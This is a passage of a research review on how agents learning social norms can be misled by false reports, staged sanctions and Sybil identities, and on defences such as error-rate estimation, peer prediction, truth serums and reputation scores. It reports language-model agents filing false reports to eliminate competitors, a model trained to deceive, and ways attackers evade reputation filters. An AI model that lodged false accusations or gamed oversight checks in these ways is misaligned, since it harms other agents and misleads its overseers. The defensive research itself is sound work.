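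Comparing several observers' reports can expose a false report, but not an insincere sanction that took place in front of everyone. Suppose a delivery firm pays someone to scold a competitor's robots whenever they stop on the pavement. Three honest observers will all correctly report the scolding, but their agreement doesn't establish whether the neighbourhood minds robots on the pavement.

Even against false reports, comparison works only if the observers are separate. Suppose three observers report whether a sanction took place, each is wrong 10% of the time, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are, which has a probability of

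$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028,$$

or 2.8%. If one party runs two of the three observers, it decides the result whenever it wants to, however accurate the third one is.

### Asking other agents to confirm a norm

The simplest way to compare observers is for one to ask another. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* describes a learner that infers candidate norms from events that regularly precede sanctions, then asks a nearby agent whether each one is really a norm. In the paper's main example, agents wander through a park where a few of them punish litterers. One learner had seen only offenders who both ate and littered before being punished. Even at its strictest setting, it had three candidate norms: against eating, against littering, and against eating and then littering. A neighbour that already knew the norm could tell it which was right.

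In a run with 100 agents, including four punishers, every agent had identified the norm by iteration 7 when learners could ask anyone who believed in it. When only punishers could confirm the norm, this took until iteration 91. But the other agents had learned the norm from punishers, directly or indirectly, so every confirmation traced back to the same four agents. Those four were acting on personal norms, and 46 of the others littered. Four misleading sanctioners could have spread a false norm just as quickly.

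Suppose an agent confirms a norm 90% of the time if the norm exists and 10% of the time if it does not. Three independent confirmations multiply the odds that the norm exists by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. If all three agents are repeating what one punisher told them, the odds should rise only ninefold. A learner should ask each agent which sanctions it saw and who issued them, then count independent sources rather than confirmations. Language-model agents that all read the same public log are not independent sources, even if they run on different models.

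A learner can also test a suspected norm by breaking it, as the paper suggests. If the norm exists only in false reports, nobody would punish the learner, which would expose the reports as false. But sanctioners who punish to mislead would readily punish the learner too, so the test would not expose them.

*How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) describes a learner called EMIL-A. If another agent tells it "you must answer when asked", or that not answering is impolite, it stores a candidate norm in working memory. The candidate becomes a belief only if the learner then sees a large enough share of the population comply. If it sees no further sign of the norm within a fixed time, it drops the candidate. An attacker that only talks therefore cannot plant a norm in such a learner, unless most agents already do what the supposed norm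 requires.

### Estimating each observer's error rate

Majority voting gives a careless observer as much weight as a careful one. A learner can do better if the same observers report on many events, because it can estimate how often each observer is wrong without finding out what happened.

Suppose observer $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whether or not there was a sanction. Two observers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

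$$a_{ij}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 2a_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

Three observers form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies:

$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

For example, if observers A and B agree on 82% of events, and each agrees with C on 58%, then A and B are each right 90% of the time and C is right 60% of the time. The same figures would arise if A and B were each right only 10% of the time and C 40%, so the learner has to assume most observers do better than chance.

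Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for medical records, where several clinicians may record different answers from a patient and nobody knows the true one. It allows any number of observers and possible answers. It also gives each observer a separate error rate for each true answer, so one that misses many sanctions but never invents any gets credit for the latter. A learner can begin with the majority's answers and then repeat two steps, which Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version, sets out:

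- Using the current error rates, estimate the probability of each possible answer for every event.
- Using those probabilities, re-estimate how often each observer gives each report when a given answer is true.

The learner stops when the estimates stop changing. In the first step, the probability that the true answer for event $j$ is $c$ is

$$P(z_j=c\mid\text{reports})\;\propto\;\pi_c\prod_w e^w[y_j^w,\,c].$$

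Here $\pi_c$ is how common answer $c$ is overall, $y_j^w$ is what observer $w$ reported, and $e^w[y_j^w,c]$ is the probability that $w$ would report $y_j^w$ if $c$ were true. Suppose sanctions and non-sanctions are equally common, and an observer that is right 90% of the time reports a sanction. Two others, each right 60% of the time, report that there was none. The odds of a sanction are 9 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the learner should believe the first observer over the other two.

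Multiplying the observers' probabilities is valid only if their mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. False identities violate this assumption. Suppose A and B belong to one party, always report the same thing, and lie about 30% of events, while C is honest and right 90% of the time. A and B each agree with C on 66% of events. The formula for three observers would rate A and B as right 100% of the time and C as right only 66% of the time, so the learner would come to distrust its only honest observer.

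The method also does not help with insincere sanctions. Honest observers of a staged scolding agree with one another, so the learner would rate them all as reliable and record the scolding with confidence. The next section covers a different approach, which judges the sanctioners themselves by whether others punish the same behaviour.

### Observers that share a model

Observers from different parties can still make the same mistakes. Suppose each observer is wrong 10% of the time, and half of these mistakes come from events that fool everyone. The table shows how often the majority would then be wrong.

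| | 3 observers | 11 observers |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes independent | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Half of each observer's mistakes shared by all | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All mistakes shared | 10% | 10% |

If each observer is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of eleven observers is wrong about 95 times less often than a majority of three. But if all observers share half of those mistakes, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time, however many observers are added.

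Copies of one language model are likely to share many mistakes. In Ashery and colleagues' conventions experiment, copies of the same model shared a hidden preference for one of two letters. The automated judge in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, which ran on GPT-5 mini, erred mainly by missing violations. A panel of three copies of that judge would probably miss many of the same violations, though Ye and Steinhardt did not test this.

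Copies of a model watching from different places can check one another's reports of what happened, but not their interpretations of it. If a bus blocks one copy's view of a street, a copy on another corner can still see what happened. But if both see a driver honk and the model tends to mistake warnings for rebukes, both will report a rebuke.

Designers can stage events whose true description they know and measure how often two observers are wrong about the same one. Among 1,000 such events, two observers that are each wrong 10% of the time should both be wrong on about 10 if their mistakes are independent, and on about 53 if half of their mistakes are shared. The test events have to resemble the ones an attacker would choose, because two observers may make independent mistakes on ordinary events and still both be misled by the same attack.

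### Paying for reports that predict other reports

The methods above take reports as given. Another approach is to give observers an incentive to report honestly, even when nobody can check the truth. Rewarding them for agreeing with one another does not achieve this. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think that the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. If she is rewarded for matching that buyer's report, she will do better to falsely report a good experience.

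Miller and colleagues' solution, called peer prediction, uses each person's report to forecast someone else's. If the buyer reports a good experience, the system forecasts a 71% chance that the other buyer will too. If she reports a bad one, it forecasts a 54% chance that the other buyer will report a good one. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. A buyer who had a bad experience believes the chance is 54%, so she expects a higher score from honesty (−0.69) than from lying (−0.75). The system can add a constant to the scores to make the payments positive. The same method could pay observers for reporting sanctions.

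This proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, but it does not rule out other equilibria. If all the other buyers report a good experience whatever happened, a buyer scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, by doing the same and −0.62 by reporting a bad one, so she will join in. Honest buyers average only about −0.63 in this example, so everyone does better if they all report good experiences than if they all tell the truth. Always reporting a bad experience is also an equilibrium, although it scores lower than honesty. Observers rewarded this way could settle on reporting a sanction at every opportunity, and none of them would gain by stopping alone.

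Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version of peer prediction that removes the profit from such uniform reports. They apply it to language models that answer questions. A separate model, which they call the expert, predicts one participant's answer $A_t$ with and without seeing another's answer $A_s$. The participant that supplied $A_s$ then scores

$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t).$$

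If everyone always gives the same answer, the expert can predict it without help, so the score is zero. In one example, three participants explain when a rule of legal evidence does not apply. One invents an exception for cases where a specialist has read the person's mind. Seeing this answer makes the expert worse at predicting another participant's answer, and the participant who gave it scores −16.7 points, while the other two score 34.9 and 33.8.

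Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, which cut its accuracy from 50.8% to 34.2% in the most heavily trained version. Further training on answers ranked by peer prediction brought it back to 43.2%, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Models that judged each answer directly, which is the more usual approach, did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the expert's size. A small expert might therefore be able to assess reports from much more capable observers, though these experiments used exam-like questions and not reports of sanctions.

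Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting earns at least as high a reward as any other equilibrium, provided that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. They call this assumption unrealistic, and a second theorem replaces it with a large, diverse pool of participants and experts whose starting beliefs are drawn independently from one population and differ only by a bounded amount. Neither theorem rules out a dishonest equilibrium with an equally high reward. For example, if all observers swapped "sanction" and "no sanction", and the experts expected this, each report would predict the others exactly as well as before.

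Copies of one language model should have more similar starting beliefs than people do, which brings them closer to what the first theorem assumes. But the theorems are about whether observers report what they believe, and copies can share a false belief. If every copy mistakes a warning for a rebuke, each copy's report predicts the others well, and they all earn high scores for honestly reporting the mistake. Peer prediction has the same limit with staged sanctions, because observers convinced by the performance will honestly report that they saw disapproval and be rewarded for it.

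An attacker may also gain more from lying than from the payments. In Miller and colleagues' example, lying lowers the expected score by less than a tenth of a point, so to deter an observer that would gain £10 from a false report, the system would have to pay more than £100 per point. A party with two false identities could avoid the loss by having both tell the same lie, if the system used one to score the other.

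### Asking what people think and what they expect others to say

Observers can be wrong about whether a group disapproves of a behaviour, but its members know what they think themselves. They may not admit it in public, as Willer and colleagues' tasters showed, so the learner has to ask them in confidence. It can learn more by asking each member both whether they personally disapprove of the behaviour and what share of the group they expect to answer yes to that question.

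Suppose 25% of members say they disapprove, but members on average expect 70% to say so. This is the pluralistic ignorance described earlier, and a learner that sees only the sanction log would make the same mistake as the members.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward honest answers to such questions. It gives high scores to answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted. In the example, 75% say they do not mind X and respondents predicted only 30%, so that answer scores well. Prelec shows that a truthful answer has the best expected score, even for respondents who believe they are in a minority.

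Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy later used the same two questions to decide which answer is correct, in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose another. Many Americans think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that many people will get it wrong. "Harrisburg" is therefore more common than predicted, so the rule selects it.

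This rule can catch an insincere sanction if enough members know about it. Suppose a learner asks whether the neighbourhood minds robots on the pavement. Sixty per cent of residents have seen only the paid scolding, so they say yes and expect 90% to agree. The other 40% know that the scolding was staged. They say no, but expect 70% to say yes because the performance was convincing. The average prediction is

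$$0.6\times90\%+0.4\times70\%=82\%.$$

Since only 60% say yes, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. A majority vote would have endorsed the false norm.

An attacker can manipulate the rule by answering yes and predicting that nobody else will. In this example, it would need to control about 18% of all respondents to make "yes" the surprisingly popular answer. The rule also needs respondents with different information. Copies of one language model that have all read the same log would give similar answers and predictions, so none would know better than the rest, as some residents do. Some copies with different experiences in memory might know better, but we do not know whether a model's confidential answer about what it approves of matches what it would do or punish.

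Telling a group what its members actually think may weaken an unpopular norm. Cecconi and colleagues cite a six-year study at the University of Virginia in which correcting students' mistaken beliefs about how much others drank greatly reduced the harm from alcohol. Those beliefs were about what other students did, not what they approved of, but the same approach may also weaken a planted norm that persists because of similar mistakes.

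### False identities

Every method so far assumes that the learner can count observers or respondents. But on an open network, one party may be able to create as many false identities (Sybil identities) as it likes.

A natural response is to give more weight to agents that others vouch for. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied this in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005). They represent a network as a graph in which a link from one agent to another records how much the first trusts the second. A reputation function scores each agent using the whole graph. The function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on the agents' names. It is sybilproof if an agent cannot use false identities to match or overtake anyone who ranked above it.

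Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, except trivial ones that give every agent the same score. An attacker can create one false identity for every agent in the network and link these identities in the same pattern as the originals, so that the graph has two identical halves. A symmetric function then gives each false identity the same score as the agent it copies, including the most trusted one. The attacker needs no links from honest agents to do this.

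The proof assumes that identities are free, that the function uses only the graph, and that no agent has a special status. A designer can avoid the result by dropping any of these assumptions. Charging a fee for each identity is the most direct method, but it also discourages honest newcomers. Cheng and Friedman concentrate on functions that are asymmetric because they measure trust outwards from a chosen agent. The learner is an obvious choice for that agent. It might score an observer by the strongest chain of trust from itself to the observer, where each chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The attacker's duplicate network then scores zero, because no chain reaches it. If an honest agent has been tricked into trusting the attacker, the false identities can score no higher than the strength of that link.

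However, limiting each identity's score does not limit the identities' combined weight. If an honest agent trusts the attacker at 0.5, the attacker could link itself to 100 false identities that each score 0.5, and a weighted vote would give them a total of 50. To prevent this, the learner has to divide a link's weight among all the identities it can reach only through that link.

These protections deal with who controls the observers, but not with what the observers have in common. If a hundred honest people each ran an observer on the same language model, every identity would be genuine, but the observers could all make the same mistakes.

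### Comparing sanctions with compliance

An insincere sanction can deceive every honest observer, but it does not immediately change how the rest of the group behaves. A learner can therefore infer norms from sanctions, infer them again from conduct alone, and check whether the results disagree. Cranefield and colleagues' learner instead combines both kinds of evidence in one probability, which can hide a disagreement.

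| What the log shows | What agents do | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions for X | Avoid X, even at some cost | An established norm, or a planted one that has caught on |
| Sanctions for X | Do X freely | A planted norm, a campaign for a new norm, or a real norm that agents often break |
| No sanctions for X | Avoid X, even at some cost | A norm so well kept that nobody needs to enforce it, or another reason to avoid X |
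| No sanctions for X | Do X freely | Probably no norm |

Suppose two routes across a park are equally good, and a firm wants its competitors to believe that the canal path is off limits. The learner expects half of all journeys to use the canal path if there is no norm against using it, and 10% if there is. Each journey along the canal path multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.2 (0.10/0.50), and each journey by the other route multiplies them by 1.8 (0.90/0.50). With enough data, the learner will infer a norm from conduct if fewer than about 26.8% of journeys use the canal path.

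The firm can send its own robots by the other route, but they would have to make about 46% of all journeys to bring the rate down that far. To convince the Bayesian learner described earlier from sanctions alone, the firm needed only about 10% of the sanctioning opportunities. Passing both tests is therefore much harder. If the canal path were also shorter, the firm's robots would lose time on every journey by the other route.

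Requiring both tests to agree makes it easier to hide a norm, because an attacker has to defeat only one of them. If the group objects to using the canal path, an attacker would need about 51% of the sanctioning opportunities to hide the objection by staying silent. But it could defeat the test of conduct by making at least 19% of all journeys and taking the canal path each time. A learner might do better to treat disagreement between the tests as a reason to investigate, for example by asking members for their private opinions.

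Comparing sanctions with conduct does not require independent observers, but the false sanctions must not influence agents' conduct. An attacker's easiest way to exploit this is to target something that agents already avoid for another reason. If the canal path is muddy and only 20% of journeys use it, a learner without information about the mud will infer a norm from conduct alone, and a few false sanctions will seem to confirm it. EMIL-A has the same weakness, because it counts how many agents comply without considering other explanations for their behaviour. Learners that compare each agent's route with the alternatives, such as those in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* and in Oldenburg and Tan's work, are safer here, but only if they have information about the drawbacks of each alternative for the agent.

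Other learners can also supply the missing compliance. In one version of Oldenburg and Tan's method, an agent that is unsure about the norms picks a set at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each norm is, and complies with that set for a while before picking again. This helps a group converge on shared norms. But suppose false sanctions have made such agents 60% sure of a norm against the canal path. They will use the path on only

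$$0.6\times10\%+0.4\times50\%=26\%$$

of their journeys. If half of the honest travellers are learners of this kind, the firm needs to make about 30% of all journeys instead of 46%. If all of them are, the false norm passes the test of conduct without a single journey by the firm's robots.

Agents may also avoid the canal path only because they have seen others punished there. To check for this, the learner can look at how agents behaved before the first sanctions, or at how agents that have not heard about the sanctions behave. If those agents use the path freely, the later compliance is a response to the sanctions and not separate evidence of a norm. A new norm would produce the same pattern, so the learner would still have to find out whether the members who now avoid the path want others to avoid it too.

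## How can misleading sanctioners be detected from their record?

A learner can keep a record of each agent's past sanctions or reports and use it to decide how much weight to give that agent's next one. The checks in the previous section only help a learner judge whether a single report is true or a single norm is real. Ye and Steinhardt tested track records on the language-model agents described earlier, which filed false reports to get rid of competitors. They tried four defences, each designed to fix a weakness in the one before.

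### From checking reports to scoring reporters

Under the naive rule, a single report removes its target from the simulation. The defence called Checked first gives a very small language model the target's recent actions, the norms and the reporter's reason, and removes the target only if the model is confident that the target broke a norm. But the system has to run the model for every report, so more reports require more computation. An agent whose report fails the check also faces no penalty, so it can file another in the next round.

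The second defence, Backfire, removes an agent if the model rejects even one of its reports. This discourages agents from flooding the system with accusations. But Backfire doesn't distinguish an honest error from a report that is part of a campaign, so it can also remove honest agents when they or the model make a mistake.

RepVote, the third defence, gives each agent a reliability score based on its whole record. If the model has accepted $v$ of the agent's reports as valid and rejected $f$ as false, the score is

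$$\rho=\frac{v+2}{v+f+3}.$$

The added numbers are equivalent to starting each agent with two valid reports and one false one, so its initial score is 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the system checks the target only when that total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a poor record needs other agents to report the same target or has to report it again. After the check, the system updates the scores of all the agents that reported the target and resets the total to zero.

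An agent can exploit this rule by mixing true reports with false ones. After 10 valid and 20 false reports, its score is 12/33, or 0.36, and two of its reports against the same target will still trigger a check. If it keeps the same mixture, its score will settle at about 1/3 and never reach zero.

The last defence, EscRepVote, penalises false reports more heavily in two ways. It counts each one three times, which alone would lower the score in this example to 12/73, or 0.16. It also makes each false report count for more than the one before, so the first adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second 6 and the third 9. Twenty false reports add 630, and the score falls to 12/643, or 0.02. The agent would then need 36 reports against the same target to trigger a check alone, but it can report each target only once per round, and the simulations last 15 rounds.

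A patient attacker could build up a good record before it starts lying. After 100 valid reports, it could make 50 false ones under RepVote before its score fell below the starting value of 2/3. Counting each false report three times would reduce this to 16, and EscRepVote's escalating penalty reduces it to five. Ye and Steinhardt show that an agent can stay above 2/3 indefinitely under RepVote if fewer than a third of its reports are false, and under the plain triple penalty if fewer than a seventh are. Under EscRepVote, an agent whose reports are false in any constant proportion above zero eventually falls below 2/3.

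That last result has a drawback for honest agents, since they also make mistakes at a fairly constant rate. Under EscRepVote, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time would have a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. This hardly matters over 15 rounds, but in a group that lasted for years, the honest agents that report most often would gradually lose their influence. Letting old mistakes expire would prevent this, but an attacker could then wait for its lies to expire too.

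### How well the defences worked

Ye and Steinhardt combined three environments with four kinds of bad agent to make 12 settings. The table shows the six settings with agents they finetuned on harmful data or explicitly told to use reports against competitors. As before, a score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| | Social media, finetuned | Chatbot, finetuned | Fishery, finetuned | Social media, told outright | Chatbot, told outright | Fishery, told outright |
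|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire performed best in five of the 12 settings, all of which used prompts that at least hinted that agents could use reports against competitors. Agents prompted this way lie so often that the system soon catches them. But with the finetuned chatbots, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than chance and the lowest score for any of the four defences. It removes some good agents because they made honest mistakes or the checking model was wrong, and this loss doesn't shrink when bad agents lie less.

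EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and beat RepVote in 10. Its lowest score was 1.77. A false report under EscRepVote reduces the influence of the agent that filed it but never removes that agent, so bad agents stay until another agent successfully reports them. This makes EscRepVote slower than Backfire against constant liars but much safer for honest agents. It is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect. It also needed less checking than Checked did in eight settings.

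Small differences between these scores may not mean much, because each is an average of only eight runs. When Ye and Steinhardt compared penalty sizes using four runs per setting, EscRepVote scored 3.40 with the finetuned advertisers instead of 2.76. In that comparison, the triple penalty did best in six of nine settings, and escalation without the extra weight never came first.

The mathematical results also apply only to a single agent that files false reports in a fixed proportion. Ye and Steinhardt point out that adaptive or coordinated attackers might still defeat a rule that passes this test. An attacker might also write posts designed to fool the checking model, which their simulations did not cover.

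### A norm learner has no written norms to check against

The main obstacle to using these scores for norm inference is that somebody has to decide which reports were valid. Ye and Steinhardt used a model to check each target's behaviour against norms they had written in advance. A learner that already had those norms would not need to infer them from sanctions.

The learner could judge sanctions by the norms it has inferred so far, counting a sanction as valid if it believes the group disapproves of the behaviour. This helps only while those beliefs are right. Suppose an attacker has hidden a norm against X from the learner, and an honest agent has sanctioned other offences 10 times and X 20 times. The learner will count those 20 sanctions as false. This gives the honest agent the same record as the liar in the earlier example, and the escalating penalty lowers its score to 0.02. The attacker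 never sanctions X, so it keeps a clean record.

If the attacker has instead planted a norm, the learner counts each of the attacker's false sanctions as valid. Twenty such sanctions would raise a newcomer's score from 0.67 to 0.96, and the attacker could use the extra weight to plant another norm. A harsher penalty for false sanctions makes the problem worse, because it silences the agents that could have corrected the learner.

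Crowdsourcing systems have the same difficulty when they score workers by their agreement with the combined answer. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked two such systems. Both alternate between averaging the workers' answers, with more weight on reliable workers, and re-estimating each worker's reliability from how close their answers were to the averages. The attackers agreed with the majority where they had little chance of changing the combined answer, which gave them more weight on the other answers. When they made up 20% of workers, they ended up with higher reliability scores than the honest workers.

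In one test, Fang and colleagues used ratings by 38 people of the emotional content of 700 short texts, on a scale from −100 to 100. They added enough malicious workers to make up 10% of the total, and the average squared shift in the targeted ratings was 93.69, or a typical shift of nearly 10 points. Malicious workers who answered at random did much less damage, so reliability scores give some protection against crude attacks. For the successful attack, Fang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see everyone else's answers. This is a strong assumption in many settings, but a public sanction log like the one in Vinitsky and colleagues' games would satisfy it. In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) designed a similar attack for yes-or-no answers on Dawid and Skene's method, described in the previous section.

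The closest parallel to a norm learner may be Community Notes, where volunteers on X rate short corrections to other people's posts. The algorithm tries to separate how helpful a note is from how lenient its raters are and whether they share its political leaning, and publishes notes that still seem helpful. A filter then discards raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's decisions. The algorithm has no outside list of helpful notes, so the filter compares raters with a standard that the raters themselves supplied.

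Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the real Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful. Some of their 10,750 simulated raters marked down every note they considered helpful, without coordinating with each other. The algorithm's filter for unreliable raters usually caught them when they made up less than 10% of the total. At about 12%, they had moved the consensus so far that the filter no longer flagged them, and the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

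By marking down only the helpful notes with one political leaning, a coordinated group could suppress at least 90% of them and leave the others almost unaffected. The group needed to make up between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate. Truong and colleagues built their simulated raters to match the algorithm's assumptions, so the attack might work better or worse with real raters. The percentages would also differ for a learner that infers norms from sanctions, but its defence could fail in the same way. It would work well against a few attackers and stop working once attackers had changed the standard it relies on.

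### Using a few trusted sources

The learner can escape this circle if it has some evidence beyond the attacker's influence. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied what a small trusted sample adds to a large untrusted one. In their model, a fraction $\alpha$ of the large sample is honest and the rest could be anything, including data an attacker designed to mislead the learner.

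If at least half of the data may be false, a learner cannot find the right answer from the large sample alone, because the attacker can fabricate data as coherent as the honest data. But Charikar and colleagues prove that for many problems, the learner can still produce a short list that contains a good answer. This is possible because false data that resemble the honest data cannot change the answer much, while very different data form a separate cluster. The learner then needs the trusted sample only to choose from the list. The number of trusted examples needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 16 answers requires only about twice as many as a list of four.

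Suppose a sanction log supports two sets of norms that differ only over X. The learner trusts a few members, who sanction X at the usual rates (30% of the time if there is a norm against it, 5% if there isn't). If the norm is real, the learner would need to watch about 14 of their opportunities to sanction X, on average, to go from even odds to 99% certainty. Asking them would be quicker. If each trusted member answers correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two matching answers would make the learner about 99% sure.

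Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) worked out in a companion paper, *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, how this could apply to raters who may collude and may even outnumber the honest ones. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection and rates a few of them personally. Reliable raters should roughly agree on the ranking, so they form one large cluster. If at least a fraction $\alpha$ of raters are reliable, there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters of that size. The manager can then keep the cluster that best matches the manager's own ratings.

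According to Steinhardt and colleagues, the manager can't skip this step because dishonest raters could copy the honest raters' pattern of scores exactly but attach the scores to different items. If the honest raters were a minority, the manager couldn't tell from the ratings alone which group was honest.

The method needs little work from the manager. Suppose the manager wants to keep a fraction $\beta$ of the items and will accept a loss of quality $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is enough for each rater to rate $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$ items and for the manager to rate $1/(\beta\epsilon^2)$. Neither number grows with the size of the crowd. If the share of reliable raters, $\alpha$, fell from a half to a quarter, each rater would have to do eight times as much work, while the manager's work would rise only slightly. The constants could be large, so these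 formulas don't show how many ratings a real system would need.

In this method, the manager also rates items after everyone else, so attackers cannot adjust their ratings to match. Many crowdsourcing systems instead insert questions with known answers, but Steinhardt and colleagues note that this fails for tasks with many good answers and may fail when raters collude. A norm learner should likewise record the sanctions first, then choose at random which acts to ask its trusted sources about. An attacker that knew which acts would be checked could behave honestly on those alone.

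But the manager in this model already knows what a good item is, whereas a newcomer to a group doesn't know what the group disapproves of and has to rely on someone else's judgement. Its operator might vouch for a few members, or it could use answers that members gave in confidence. It could also use records from before any attacker was present, much as Magistrali and Shani used attack-free logs to forecast a group's response to attackers. Old records don't help if the norm has changed since.

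Trusted sources can also be honest but unrepresentative. If an operator vouches only for members from its own company, and the company's robots avoid the canal path for insurance reasons, the learner will conclude that everyone who uses the path is an outlier. A second large cluster of sanctioners may be a part of the group with different norms rather than an attack, in which case the learner should keep both answers from its list. A small number of trusted members is also an attractive target, because an attacker that bribed or hacked two or three of them might not need to deceive anyone else.

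### Tests on the sanction log

A learner with too few trusted sources to check every norm can look for patterns in the log that honest sanctioning seldom produces. None of the norm-learning experiments described so far included such tests, so the examples here are calculated from the invented rates used throughout.

The most direct test is to leave out each sanctioner in turn and infer the norm again. Suppose each of 20 agents has 20 opportunities to sanction X. The group doesn't mind X, but three attackers sanction it every time, and the others sanction it by mistake on 5% of their opportunities. X is then sanctioned on 77 of 400 opportunities, or about 19%, and the Bayesian learner is almost certain that there is a norm against it. Leaving out one attacker lowers the rate to 15%, but the learner still gives the norm a probability of about 78%.

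The three attackers needed to plant this norm are therefore also enough to keep it in place when the learner ignores any one of them. A learner that scored each agent against the norm it inferred from everyone else would make the same mistake, since the other two attackers would support each one. The learner can do better by measuring how much the rate changes when it ignores an agent, instead of checking whether its conclusion changes. Removing an attacker lowers the rate by about four percentage points, while removing an honest agent raises it by slightly less than one.

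Fang and colleagues built a defence on this principle. They measured how much the combined answers changed when they left out each worker, then removed the workers with the most influence. This reduced the damage more than their other defence, which divided the answers to each question into groups, averaged each group and took the median of the averages. But the comparison was uneven, because the first defence required knowing that an attack was under way and how many workers were malicious. Both defences remained vulnerable when a large share of the workers were malicious.

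An agent may have a lot of influence simply because it does most of the enforcing. In the simulated park from the previous section, four of the 100 agents did all the punishing at first, and a learner that removed them would have failed to detect the norm. An attacker can evade the test by spreading misleading sanctions across many agents, so that each has little influence.

A related test is how concentrated the sanctions are. In the group of 20, the three attackers issue 60 of the 77 sanctions on X, or 78%. Three average members enforcing a real norm would issue 15%. The comparison should allow for how many opportunities to sanction each agent had. Even then, moderators and wardens issue far more than their share, and groups often want them to. An attacker could spread the sanctions out by recruiting others or using false identities, which would also let it abandon a bad record.

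Ye and Steinhardt propose that every few rounds, an agent would have to review the conduct of another agent chosen at random. They suggest this to collect more reports, but it would also make this test fairer. Agents would have similar opportunities, an attacker could not choose its targets, and a learner would have a clear record of approval whenever a reviewer found nothing wrong. They add that any such scheme would create new ways to attack it.

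Timing may reveal that several sanctioners are working together. Suppose ten agents each sanction X once, at unrelated times within a period of 1,000 minutes. They form 45 pairs, and the expected number of pairs that act within a minute of each other is about 0.09, so three such pairs would be surprising. But agents often have innocent reasons to act at the same time. Ten neighbours may all complain when somebody starts a leaf blower at seven on a Sunday morning, and most agents on Moltbook fetch instructions every 30 minutes, which could make strangers look coordinated. The learner can allow for some of this by comparing only sanctions for different acts by different offenders. An attacker can pass this test by adding random delays, so it will mainly catch careless attackers.

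Checking whether sanctioners obey the rule they enforce can also help expose misleading ones. A delivery firm that wants the pavement to itself has to keep using it while scolding competitors for doing so. This test is harder to evade without losing the benefit of the deception, because obeying the rule would mean giving up the pavement. The easiest way around the test is again to have an apparently unrelated agent do the scolding.

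But hypocrisy is weak evidence that a norm is false. The students in the vegetarian cooperatives were hypocrites in this sense, but their rules were real. Rules may also apply differently to different members. For example, an ambulance driver who honks at cars in the bus lane is not a hypocrite for driving in it.

The last test looks for sudden shifts. If agents sanctioned X on five of the last 100 opportunities and then on 24 of the next 100, the change is very unlikely to be chance. Truong and colleagues suggest such a test for Community Notes. As the number of coordinated bad raters grew in their simulations, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to about 1%, while the share of other notes rose slightly. A large drop for one kind of note could be a warning. But the platform would first have to sort notes into the right kinds. Because the algorithm's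 estimates of political leaning can be inaccurate, Truong and colleagues conclude that the platform needs an outside way to classify notes. A norm learner also has to define X consistently. If it groups robots that stop on the pavement with robots that block a doorway, a shift in sanctions for one may disappear in the average.

Genuine norm change can also be sudden. After a robot knocks over a child, a neighbourhood may start objecting within a day to something it had tolerated for years. Protests often begin with a few determined people and no single event, so a learner that expects real change to involve many sanctioners and a reason people can check might mistake an early protest for an attack. The log looks the same in both cases at that stage, and a learner that suppressed the early sanctions could also suppress the protest.

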